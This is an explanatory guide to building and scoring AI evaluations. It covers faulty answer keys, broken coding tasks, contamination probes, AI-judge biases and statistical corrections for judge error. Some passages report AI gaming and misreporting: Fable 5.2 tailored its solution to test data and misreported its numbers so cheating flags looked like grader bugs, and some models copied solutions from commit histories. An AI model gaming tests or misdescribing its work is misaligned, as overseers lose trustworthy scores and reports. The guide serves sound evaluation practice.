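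*From Small to Large* (2026) reported a similar result for medical exam questions. An AI auditor rated the answer keys of 612 questions, and 125 of its flags survived a second check. Removing those 125 questions raised the accuracy of all 12 models by two to three points. The models' order stayed the same, except that one of two tied models moved slightly ahead of the other.

Rankings change little when a fault affects every model alike. In the MMLU case, which is extreme, correcting the 61 keys for which all 12 models had the right answer gives each model another 61 marks, or 1.1 percentage points, and cannot change their order. Faults that affect models differently are more likely to distort rankings. For example, a test that requires a particular function name favours any model that happens to choose it.

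Wrong answer keys matter more when a score has to meet a threshold. Suppose the shop allows its assistant to wrongly pay at most 8% of excluded claims. If 5% of the answer keys for those claims are wrong, the shop cannot tell whether an assistant with a measured error rate of 7% meets the limit.

The effect on rankings is hard to determine for the two coding benchmarks. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders cannot recalculate the scores without the broken tasks. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail, including the audit's results, any hidden requirements in the tests, the checks for leaked answers, and a second score on the cleaner tasks. This is a reasonable demand, and meeting it would take OpenAI little extra work because the reviewers have already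 assessed the tasks.

### The ceiling on an honest score

Suppose that correct work cannot pass 30% of the tasks in a suite, and that these tasks are otherwise no harder than the rest. A system that truly succeeds 90% of the time can then earn marks only on the remaining 70%, so its score is 0.70 × 0.90 = 63%. A system that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%. In general:

observed score = (1 − share of impossible tasks) × true success rate

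Both systems look mediocre, and the gap between them has shrunk from ten points to seven, which makes it harder to distinguish from chance. Lenient tests also shrink the gap, but they raise the scores. If correct work fails on 25% of the tasks and any attempt passes on another 5%, the two systems score 68% and 61%.

A perfect system would score only 70% on the first of these suites, so a system that scores higher is getting marks for something other than correct work.

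SWE-Bench Pro seems to be a case of this. The leading score on its 731 public tasks rose in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 tasks. Of the 249 tasks the engineers found broken, about 69 (9.4% of the benchmark) had tests that were too lenient, which does not lower the score that correct work can reach. The other 180 or so were too strict, unclear or misleading, which leaves about 551 tasks that correct work could reliably pass. The AI agents' lower counts of broken tasks give about 561. On either count, the best model passed at least 26 more tasks than correct work could reliably pass.

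A model could pass a task labeled "broken" for several reasons. It may have guessed an unstated requirement, or the reviewers may have judged the task too severely. The model may also have had access to the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. Finally, the model may have learned the answer in training.

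A model may have memorised answers even if its total score is below the benchmark's ceiling. SWE-bench Verified has at least 82 flawed tasks, so its ceiling is at most about 84% if correct work fails on all of them. The leading score in February was below that, at 80.9%, yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter named "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had gained such a parameter in about version 4.1. It is therefore worth checking individual passes on broken tasks as well as the total.

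Memorised answers and broken tasks together can reverse a ranking. Suppose 30% of the tasks are impossible, and a system with a true success rate of 80% has memorised the expected answers to half of them. Its score rises from 56% to 0.56 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 71%. A system with a true success rate of 90% and no memorised answers scores only 63%.

### Testing for memorised answers

OpenAI tested directly for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in versions chosen to avoid extended reasoning. GPT-5 received the full details of each SWE-bench Verified task, including the reference solution. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal what it remembered, and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. For the most serious cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's questions had not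 given too much away.

All three models could reproduce details of at least some tasks. Gemini recited parts of a task description and its solution when GPT-5 gave it only the task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment from the changed code. The same kind of probe found fewer and milder cases of recall on SWE-Bench Pro, and no model produced a complete solution from memory.

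This is strong evidence that the models had seen the tasks, but it does not show how much the exposure raised their scores, because a model can remember a solution that it could also have worked out. Estimates of the effect usually compare familiar problems with unfamiliar ones. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, which found performance gaps of 32% to 62.5% between the problems in two older coding benchmarks that most resembled training data and those that least resembled it. Memory may not explain the whole gap, since problems that appear often on the internet are probably also more routine.

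Keeping tasks private helps protect them, but they can still leak. Chandra and colleagues asked physicists for problems whose answers were not public, but some of the physicists had used AI tools to help solve them, which may have leaked the answers. One solution also appeared in print after the tests. FrontierMath keeps all but 12 of its problems private, but OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset.

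The shop's refund requests are unlikely to be on the internet, so its own staff are a more likely source of leaks. If a developer pastes a few difficult test cases into the assistant's instructions as examples, the assistant will pass those cases and its score will rise without any improvement on other requests. The shop should hide some test tasks from the people who write the instructions.

### Checks before anyone trusts the suite

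Automated checks of every task should come before human review, because human review takes a lot of time. If five engineers each review 286 tasks, that is 1,430 reviews.

**A reference solution must pass.** Someone supplies a known correct answer for each task and runs it through the graders. If it fails, the task or a grader is faulty. The shop could have an employee handle each request with the same tools as the assistant. That would reveal problems such as a task nobody could decide because the order record is missing.

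The person who writes the reference solution should work only from what the system will see. Every task in SWE-bench Verified comes with the original developer's fix, which passes the tests, but at least 82 of the tasks are flawed. If a test requires a function name that the description omits, the developer's fix still passes because it was written as part of the same change as the test. A second engineer working only from the description would probably choose another name and fail the test, which would expose the flaw.

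It also helps to test the grader with a reference solution that does exactly what the instructions say and no more. In several tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, the instructions were to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one. Anthropic reports that models such as Claude lost marks for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better. A reference solution that reached exactly the stated score would have failed, revealing the mistake.

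**An agent that does nothing must fail.** In the audit that Caban describes, do-nothing agents passed 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench because when an agent should refuse a request, the correct outcome is to leave everything unchanged. To pass one of the shop's 76 refusal tasks, the assistant should therefore have to leave everything unchanged, tell the customer that the refund is refused, and give the correct reason.

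The shop can run other useless assistants in the same way. One that refunds everybody would make the right payment decision in 124 of the 200 tasks, or 62%. Those tasks aren't necessarily faulty, but anyone reading a score of 70% should know about that 62%. Submitting deliberately flawed attempts is a good way to test whether a grader is too lenient. The shop could submit a refund of twice the correct amount, or a correct refund with a reply that misstates the policy, and check that both fail.

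**Evaluators should inspect the tasks that no model passes.** Anthropic advises that a task is usually broken if a frontier model fails it in 100 out of 100 trials. Studies of question-and-answer benchmarks support this. In *From Small to Large*, 65 of the 107 medical questions that all 12 models missed had doubtful answer keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined VQA v2, a benchmark of questions about pictures, each answered by ten people. The study counted an official answer as disputed if at most three of the ten had given it. For example, only one person had given the official answer "photoshop". Overall, 13% of official answers were disputed, compared with 53% for the questions that every model failed.

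Failure by every model is weaker evidence of a fault for some kinds of question. Under a looser definition of "disputed", 79% of the open-ended questions that all models failed were disputed, compared with only 1% of the yes-or-no questions that all models failed. A task that nobody passes may also be worth keeping. One physics problem, which no agent solved, asks for an equation that would produce a given curve. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that its solution involves some play on the terms in the question, but they kept the problem because researchers face similar puzzles with imprecise data.

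Reading transcripts is the way to find out which explanation is right. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader rejected "96.12" because it did not match the expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness and could not be reproduced exactly. After repairs and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%. Because both changes affected the second score, the two scores don't show how much of the 53-point rise came from the repairs.

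**Models should review the tasks before people do.** A model can read every task, look for missing information and try to solve the task without the key. People can then concentrate on the tasks it flags. In the medical audit, the AI auditor did not know how other models had answered, or whether a question came from the difficult groups or from a control group that every model had answered correctly. It also had to choose its own answer before rating the key. These are good precautions, because a reviewer who starts from someone else's answer can easily find reasons for it. All 125 flags that survived were in the difficult groups, and none were among the 60 control questions.

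Sixty flags survived in one of those groups, the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. Only four were for plainly wrong keys and two for outdated ones. Another 39 were for ambiguous or flawed questions, and 15 were for questions with another equally defensible answer. A model can flag a question that has two good answers, but someone who understands the test's purpose still has to decide whether to rewrite the question, accept both answers or drop it.

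### What audits miss

Models make some of the same mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a multiple-choice test about images. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 26%. So when three models agree on an answer that differs from the key, they may all be making the same mistake.

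When models all give the same answer and it differs from the key, deciding which is wrong still takes judgement. On MMLU, Yue and Vance found the key at fault in every case they could resolve. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which treated the key as correct, compared eight AI answers to each medical question. By the key, 13% to 22% of the unanimous answers were wrong on three benchmarks, and 79% were wrong on a harder one, MedXpertQA. Some of those errors may be faults in the keys, but probably not all. When the models were given retrieved evidence against their shared answer, they changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the answers that were wrong by the key and only 3.3% to 5.5% of those that were right. Telling the models to play devil's advocate, without new evidence, changed none of the 746 shared answers. An AI reviewer should therefore be given the relevant textbook or policy, and a person should settle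 the disputes.

AI validators can also accept faulty answer keys too readily. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested them on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is supposed to be more acceptable than the other. The validators agreed with the majority of native speakers on about 94% to 95% of pairs, slightly better than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose official label native speakers did not support, while a single person caught 47%. Most of the labels were right, so a validator that almost never objected could still score very well on agreement. A team should test its AI reviewer by planting errors in the suite and counting how many the reviewer finds.

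Even a reliable signal can miss most of the faulty keys. Yue and Vance's questions included 85 whose keys MMLU-Redux had already corrected. All 12 models agreed against the old key on only 34 of these, so an audit that relied on unanimity would have missed the other 51, or 60%.

Reviewing only the failures also biases the score. Reviewers can find correct work that failed but not bad work that passed, so every correction raises the score. Suppose the shop's assistant passes 172 of 200 tasks, and staff review the 28 failures and find that ten were correct. The score rises from 86% to 91%. But if ten of the 172 passes were wrong, the true score is still 86%, and the review has made the reported score less accurate.

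This bias could affect the 2026 audits to different degrees. OpenAI chose SWE-bench Verified tasks that a model often failed. The filter for SWE-Bench Pro also checked for lenient tests, but the engineers found more than twice as many among the flagged tasks as the AI agents did, which suggests that such tests are easy to overlook. Chandra and colleagues went back to the experts when Astra's answers appeared to be wrong, so a faulty solution that matched Astra's answer would have received less attention.

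The shop can correct for this by reviewing a random sample of passes along with the failures. If staff read 50 of the 172 passes and find three that should have failed, a rough estimate is that ten of the 172 are wrong. Whoever reads the sample should not know which model produced each transcript, especially if the team hopes a particular model will win.

Evaluators who change a task or answer key need to score the old model again, as they would after changing a rubric. They should also give the suite a new version number so that nobody mixes old and new scores. Epoch AI kept the old version of FrontierMath available and recalculated scores for a selection of earlier models on the new version.

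## Choosing a scoring method: code, AI judges and people

Once the tasks and answer keys are sound, the team has to choose how to score each trial. Anthropic recommends using code where possible, AI judges where code won't work, and people sparingly, to check the other graders. But each kind of grader makes different mistakes, and different parts of a task often suit different graders.

### Code

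The simplest code grader compares the output with a stored answer, character by character. It suits answers with only one sensible form, such as a product code or the letter of a multiple-choice option. For other answers, programmers can loosen the comparison by ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization, searching for a pattern, or accepting any text close enough to the expected answer. A looser comparison also accepts some wrong answers. For example, if the correct reply grants a $40 refund, a grader that only searches for "$40" would pass "We cannot refund your $40."

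Numeric answers need a tolerance, the largest difference from the expected value that still counts as correct. With a tolerance of 0.01, the CORE-Bench grader would have accepted 96.12 in place of 96.124991…. But that tolerance is much too loose when the right answer is 0.02, and needlessly strict when it is five million. If the answers vary that much in size, a percentage tolerance works better. For refunds the tolerance should be zero, because a customer who is owed $40 and gets $39.99 has been underpaid.

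When a model writes code, teams usually grade it with automated tests. SWE-bench Verified uses some tests that fail on the original code and must pass after the fix, to check that the fix works, and others that already pass and must keep passing, to check that it broke nothing else. Teams can add static analysis, which examines code without running it and can find some security holes and untidy code that tests miss.

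For agents that take actions, code can inspect the final state of a database or file system. A good check also covers what should have stayed the same, because the refund assistant might pay the right $40 but also cancel the customer's other order.

Scoring code marks any outcome that its author did not foresee as a failure, as it did when Claude Opus 4.5 used the loophole it found in the flight-booking task. Whether that score was right depends on who the test is for. A traveller would call the booking a success, but the airline might call it a failure and want to close the loophole before its customers find it. Somebody has to read the transcript, decide whether the outcome should pass, and then either add it to the accepted outcomes or change the policy in the task.

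### Grading the result or the steps

A grader can also check how the agent reached its result, although Anthropic advises against prescribing the steps. In Anthropic's example of a login page with a security hole, one check requires the agent to read a file in the login folder, edit a file and run the tests. An agent that found the faulty line with a search command might fail that check even if it fixed the hole correctly.

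Grading only the result is also risky because an agent can sometimes get it by a shortcut. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes running Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a Terminal-Bench task that asks for a faster program. The grader measured one function. The model did an unusual amount of the work outside that function and tailored its solution to the test data. A grader relying only on that measurement would have counted this as a real improvement.

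A reasonable compromise is to forbid particular steps, such as paying before the identity check, and leave the rest to the agent.

### AI judges with a reference answer

An AI judge's easiest task is deciding whether an answer means the same as a reference answer. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) found in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* that even on this task, the choice of judge can change which model ranks first.

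Omni-MATH-2 is a revised version of Omni-MATH, a benchmark of 4,428 olympiad-level maths problems. A mathematician reviewed every problem, edited 647 and tagged 247 that do not suit this kind of scoring, such as requests for a proof. The remaining 4,181 problems form the clean part of Omni-MATH-2. Five models answered these, and two judges scored the same answers: Omni-Judge, an inexpensive model that Omni-MATH's creators trained for the purpose, and GPT-5 mini, a general-purpose model from OpenAI.

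| Model | Score from Omni-Judge | Score from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4% | 89.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.5% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.9% | 79.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro comes third with one judge and first with the other. To see which judge was right, two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Excluding faulty problems, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of these cases. It had usually misjudged whether two expressions were equal. In one case, the reference answer was 1/2 + √93/6 and the model had written (3 + √93)/6, which is the same number.

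The 96.4% is a share of the disagreements, not of all answers. The judges agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers, so Omni-Judge was wrong on roughly 7% of them, plus any on which both judges made the same mistake. GPT-5's total hardly changed because those errors went in both directions, so a team that looked only at the total would have missed them. The judges' totals differ by about 44 answers, so Omni-Judge marked wrong about 191 answers that GPT-5 mini marked correct, and marked correct about 147 that GPT-5 mini marked wrong.

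The choice of judge mattered more on harder problems. When both judges graded Gemini 3 Pro, Omni-Judge's score was 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini's on the easiest quarter of the problems and 12 points lower on the hardest quarter. Even with a reference answer, a judge has to follow the algebra well enough to see that two answers agree.

A stronger judge does not help when the scoring method does not fit the task. On 28 of the tagged problems, GPT-5 correctly replied that a diagram or other information was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. Both judges also marked many good estimates wrong on problems where the original contest gave points for getting close. Ballon and colleagues therefore recommend allowing verdicts other than "correct" and "incorrect", such as partial credit or a justified refusal to answer.

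### AI judges with a rubric

Most free text has no single reference answer, so the judge scores it against a rubric. The shop can write the rubric as true-or-false statements about a reply, such as "The reply says whether the customer will get a refund" and "Every date and amount in the reply matches the order record."

If a rubric uses a numerical scale, it should describe what the numbers mean, because otherwise people who agree about the quality of a response can give it different scores. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked researchers to score proposals for AI safety research from 1 to 5, with a 1 defined as comparable to the output of a typical language model and a 5 as comparable to a proposal from a full-time AI safety researcher.

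Anthropic advises using a separate AI judge for each quality. If one judge scores accuracy and tone together, a warm apology may offset a wrong date in the score. Anthropic also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks enough information, because a judge that has to choose may make something up.

Adding scored examples to the judge's instructions does not reliably improve its scoring. When Baig and colleagues tried it, some models improved and others did not. The models' written justifications suggested that they often used the examples to infer a particular researcher's preferred techniques, which would not help them judge an unfamiliar proposal.

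### Choosing between two answers

A judge can also read two replies and pick the better one. This suits qualities that are easier to compare than to measure, such as clarity. But the shop can't use this comparison to decide whether a reply is good enough to send, because the better of the two may still be bad.

Comparing answers also introduces **position bias**, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured it by showing judges each pair in both orders and checking whether they gave the same verdict. On 1,120 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was inconsistent on 25.3%, the small model Qwen3 4B on 44.4% and the older Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. Stronger models also struggled when the answers were similar in quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of the pairs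 in a harder set, where one model had written all the answers to each question. These rates include some ordinary randomness, since a judge may change its verdict even when the order stays the same. Running each order several times would separate this randomness from position bias.

Models from 2026 still have the bias. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, a model's estimate of the probability that one was better changed by up to 25 percentage points. Models whose estimates changed more tended to agree less with the experts. The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie, which doubles the number of judgements.

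A judge can also contradict itself across pairs, for example by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Feng and colleagues think this happens because judges apply different standards to different pairs, and call it situational preference. Having the judge write a rubric for the question first reduced inconsistency between the two orders by 16.1% and contradictions across pairs by 11.0%. Panels of several judges improved consistency by up to 15%, while longer reasoning helped only a little.

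**Length bias** is a judge's tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of content, and **self-preference bias** is its tendency to prefer text it wrote itself. Feng and colleagues cite studies of these biases from 2023 and 2024, so a team should measure both in the judge it uses. To test for length bias, the shop could take 50 replies, have someone pad each one without adding information, and ask the judge to compare the two versions in both orders. A judge that picks the padded version 40 times out of 50 is rewarding length.

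Self-preference is harder to measure, because the replies a judge prefers from its own model may be better. The shop would need to compare the judge's choices with those of people, or of judges from other companies, on the same pairs. The Omni-MATH-2 scores provide a little evidence on whether a judge favours other models from the same company. When GPT-5 mini replaced Omni-Judge as the judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro gained 6.5 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 gained only one, so GPT-5 mini did not obviously favour the other OpenAI model. But scoring against a reference answer leaves little room for preference, and the result might be different if GPT-5 mini were scoring style.

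### People

People can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a rubric, but they may need several minutes for each judgement. Feng and colleagues had 20 graduate-level researchers compare pairs of answers to 50 questions. Each comparison took 7.3 minutes on average when the answers came from models of very different ability, and 10.4 minutes when they came from the same model. At the slower rate, judging every pair among six answers to one question takes 15 comparisons, or 2.6 hours.

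Reviewers also get tired and can miss subtle errors in long answers. A team can check for fatigue by repeating a few early items near the end of a session and seeing whether the scores change.

Reviewers can also be misled by a model's explanation of its work. When peralice skimmed the transcripts in which a grader had flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, the model's account made the flags look like grader bugs. A closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its code and that the flags were right. Sometimes the grader is wrong. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether models would sabotage research without being prompted to. An AI judge reported some cases, but staff reviewed them by hand and attributed them all to errors by the judge. In either situation, the reviewer has to check what the model did as well as its explanation.

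Two people who score the same answer often disagree. Feng and colleagues cite agreement rates of 66% and 63% from two earlier evaluations that used human preferences. Using their own measure of consistency, they found that people were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs in complex tasks, no better than the best models.

Some disagreement comes from careless mistakes, such as misreading a reply or clicking the wrong box. Adding graders and taking the majority label reduces the effect of these mistakes. If three graders each mislabel 10% of items, independently of one another, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%.

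Graders also disagree when a question has several defensible answers. In that case, adding graders only measures the split more precisely. Suppose 60% of competent reviewers prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B. Two reviewers chosen at random will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Even an AI judge that always picks the majority's favourite will match a random reviewer only 60% of the time. A low agreement rate therefore does not necessarily mean the judge is bad or the reviewers were careless.

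The simplest way to tell a misreading from a real disagreement is to have the graders discuss the item. Pointing to the relevant sentence clears up a misreading. If the graders still disagree after rereading the reply, the rubric may have a gap that the team needs to fill. If the rubric is clear and the graders differ in taste, the team should record the split and not force a single correct label.

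### Judging research proposals

TASTE illustrates how hard it is to get dependable labels for a question of taste. Baig and colleagues wanted to know how well AI models could match experienced researchers' judgments of AI safety proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals, with four assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

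Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the proposal. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was higher, at 68%, only where the researcher reported strong confidence, which was the case in less than a fifth of the comparisons.

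The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which a confident researcher scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. Other researchers' scores supported these labels an estimated 77% of the time. Choosing clear cases is a sensible way to build a test with right answers, but it means the 77% is weak evidence of how often experts agree on a typical pair of proposals.

The best model, Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels at its highest reasoning setting and 48% at its lowest. Almost all the others scored within the range that guessing could produce, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, despite being among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points in either direction, so the order of the models means little.

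Baig and colleagues found one fixable cause of the models' errors. Against the rubric's instructions, the models focused on how well a proposal answered the question behind it. Their justifications relied on that question 42% of the time when both proposals answered the same one, and 5% when the proposals answered different ones. Removing the question from the judge's input raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared a question. The sample is small, but the result suggests that leaving out distracting material may work better than telling a judge to ignore it.

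A commenter on the online post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or tools. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The objection is fair, and both the 60% and the 77% might rise with more time and better tools.

Graders can avoid questions of taste when the work produces a result they can measure. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model planned the experiments, and a fixed coding agent carried them out. The score was based on how much computing it took to match the best attempt by human experts (24 in all). Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). TASTE and TasteVal test different skills, so their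 results do not conflict. But TasteVal did not need experts to agree on what good research looks like, because its scores were based on experimental results.

### Scoring the refund assistant

The shop can go through its criteria one at a time. If a program can look up the answer, code should grade that criterion. If the answer requires reading but two staff members would agree on it, an AI judge can grade it. If staff would disagree, the shop should first try to rewrite the criterion, and have people grade it if that fails.

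Code checks the refund record. In the kettle task, it confirms that the database holds exactly one refund of $40, that the money went to the right customer, that the identity check came before the payment, and that no other order changed. In a task where the correct response is to refuse, it confirms that no money left the account.

One AI judge then checks whether the reply is true, using the order record, the final refund record and the relevant section of the policy. Another judge checks whether the reply is clear. It is given only the customer's message and the reply, because the customer will not have the policy in front of them. Each judge answers "pass", "fail" or "unknown" and quotes the sentence on which it based its answer, so that staff can check the verdict quickly.

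The shop also has to combine the verdicts. A weighted average is risky. If the refund counts for half the marks and truth and clarity for a quarter each, a correct refund with a clear but false reply earns 75%. The shop should instead require a pass on both the refund and the truth of the reply, and report clarity separately.

The shop should not count an "unknown" as a pass or drop it from the score. Suppose 160 of 200 trials pass, 20 fail and 20 are unknown. If the other verdicts are right, the true pass rate is between 80% and 90%, depending on how many of the unknowns are really passes. Dropping the unknowns would give 160 out of 180, or 89%, which is near the top of that range.

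Staff settle the unknowns and any trial where a judge changes its verdict on a second run or contradicts the code, such as by passing a reply that promises a refund when the database contains none. Two staff members mark each disputed trial separately, then compare their reasons. If they still disagree because the policy is unclear, the person responsible for the policy decides, and the shop adds the decision to the rubric.

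Staff should also mark a random sample of the trials that nobody disputed, because a judge can be wrong without any sign of doubt. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI judges both pass bad outputs and fail good ones. A small set of human labels can be used to correct the score for those errors.

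## Checking an AI judge against people and correcting its score

The simplest way to check an AI judge is to have people label some of the same outputs and measure how often the judge agrees with them. That percentage is easy to misread when most outputs are good. Suppose the refund shop's staff label 200 replies for truthfulness and find 180 true and 20 false. A judge that passes every reply agrees with the staff on 180, or 90%, but catches none of the false ones. A second judge that passes 162 of the true replies and fails 18 of the false ones also agrees with the staff on 180.

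High agreement also leaves a lot of room for error in the total score. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that if a judge is right about a share r of outputs, its score can be off by as much as 1 − r in either direction. With 90% agreement, a model that truly passes 80% of tasks could score as low as 70% or as high as 90% if all the judge's mistakes go the same way. Leading models often differ by only a few points, and to guarantee that they are ranked correctly, agreement would have to be above 99% for every one of them.

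An AI judge is most likely to rank models in the wrong order when they are better than the judge. For example, suppose the judge's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions are used as the key, and 80 of them are right. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, for a true score of 85%. Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, for a true score of 95%. But model A shares 15 of the judge's 20 mistakes, so it scores 95% against the key, while model B shares only five and scores 85%. Real models do not overlap this neatly, but when Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B's answers, 79% of which were right, as the key for MMLU, the ranking of the ten leading models of July 2024 was badly scrambled.

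### Sensitivity, specificity and the raw score

Describing a judge's mistakes takes two numbers. Sensitivity, written q1, is the share of good outputs that the judge passes. Specificity, written q0, is the share of bad outputs that it fails. The judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%, while the second judge has 90% for both.

A team estimates these from a calibration set, outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose the shop's staff label replies, without seeing the judge's verdicts, until they have 100 good and 100 bad. The judge passes 90 of the good replies and fails 70 of the bad ones, so q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.7. Staff should look for the bad replies among all replies. If they searched only among those the judge had failed, every bad reply they found would be one it had failed, and the judge's specificity would appear to be 100%.

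Now let θ be the true share of good replies. The judge passes a share q1 of the good ones and wrongly passes a share 1 − q0 of the bad ones, so its expected raw score is

p = q1θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ) = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + 1 − q0

For the shop's judge, this is p = 0.6θ + 0.3. If 75% of replies are good, the raw score is also 75%, because the two kinds of mistake cancel out. If only half are good, the raw score is 60%, which is too high, and if 95% are good, it is 87%, which is too low. The judge also shrinks real differences, so a true improvement of ten points raises the raw score by only six.

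Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction (1978), which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for AI judges. If the shop's judge passes 80% of replies, the corrected score is (0.80 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or about 83%.

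### How uncertain the corrected score is

Suppose the 80% comes from 1,000 judged replies. If the shop ignored the judge's mistakes and allowed only for the luck of which replies it tested, it would report 80% ± 2.5 points at 95% confidence, a range that doesn't include the corrected score.

The corrected score is much less certain, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity each rest on only 100 labels. Lee and colleagues give a simple formula for its variance:

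variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

Here n is the number of judged replies, and m0 and m1 are the numbers of bad and good replies in the calibration set. For the shop, the three terms in the square brackets are 0.000160, 0.000058 and 0.000625, which add up to 0.000843. Dividing by 0.6² gives 0.00234, and the square root of that is 0.048. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about ±9.5 points, so the true score could reasonably be anywhere from 74% to 93%.

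Judging more replies would hardly help. Even with a million, the margin would be ±8.5 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the third term, the judge's sensitivity. The shop would do better to label more good replies. Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing up the labels gives about 140 good replies and 60 bad ones, which would reduce the margin to ±8.7 points for the same amount of work. The rule requires rough values for q1 and q0, which a team can get from a pilot of about ten labels of each kind.

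Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with the same sensitivity, specificity and sample sizes as the shop's. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at the few true scores where the judge's mistakes canceled out. Intervals around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time, which is the intended rate. For these intervals, they adjusted the formula slightly, adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each calibration count, which helps when there are few labels. They also tried the method on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. The margins there were roughly ±9 to ±13 points, too wide to separate most competing models.

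With such wide margins, the shop might not need the judge at all. If staff labelled a random sample of 200 replies and the shop reported the share they passed, the margin would be ±5.2 points. Lee and colleagues worked out that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on both before its corrected score can have a smaller margin than human labels alone, even if it scores an unlimited number of outputs. At 90%, the margin is smaller only if the true score is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where the judging is easier, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was.

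Rogan–Gladen's main advantage is that a team can reuse the calibration set. When the shop tests its next version, the judge can score another 1,000 replies, and the shop can correct the result without new labels. But this works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the new replies.

### A false improvement

Suppose the shop releases a new version of its assistant that writes more persuasively but is no more truthful. The true score is 70% before and after. The judge still passes 90% of good replies, but because the bad replies are now more convincing, it catches only 50% of them instead of 70%. The raw score therefore rises six points, from 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.3 = 72% to 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.5 = 78%.

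If the shop corrects both scores with its old calibration set, the false gain grows from six points to ten. The old version's corrected score is 70%, which is right, but the new version's is (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 80%.

Fiedler (2026) studies this failure in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. The denominator of the correction, q0 + q1 − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Dividing by J magnifies any mismatch between the old calibration and the new outputs. The shop's J is 0.6, so a mismatch grows by two thirds, but with a J of 0.1 it would grow tenfold.

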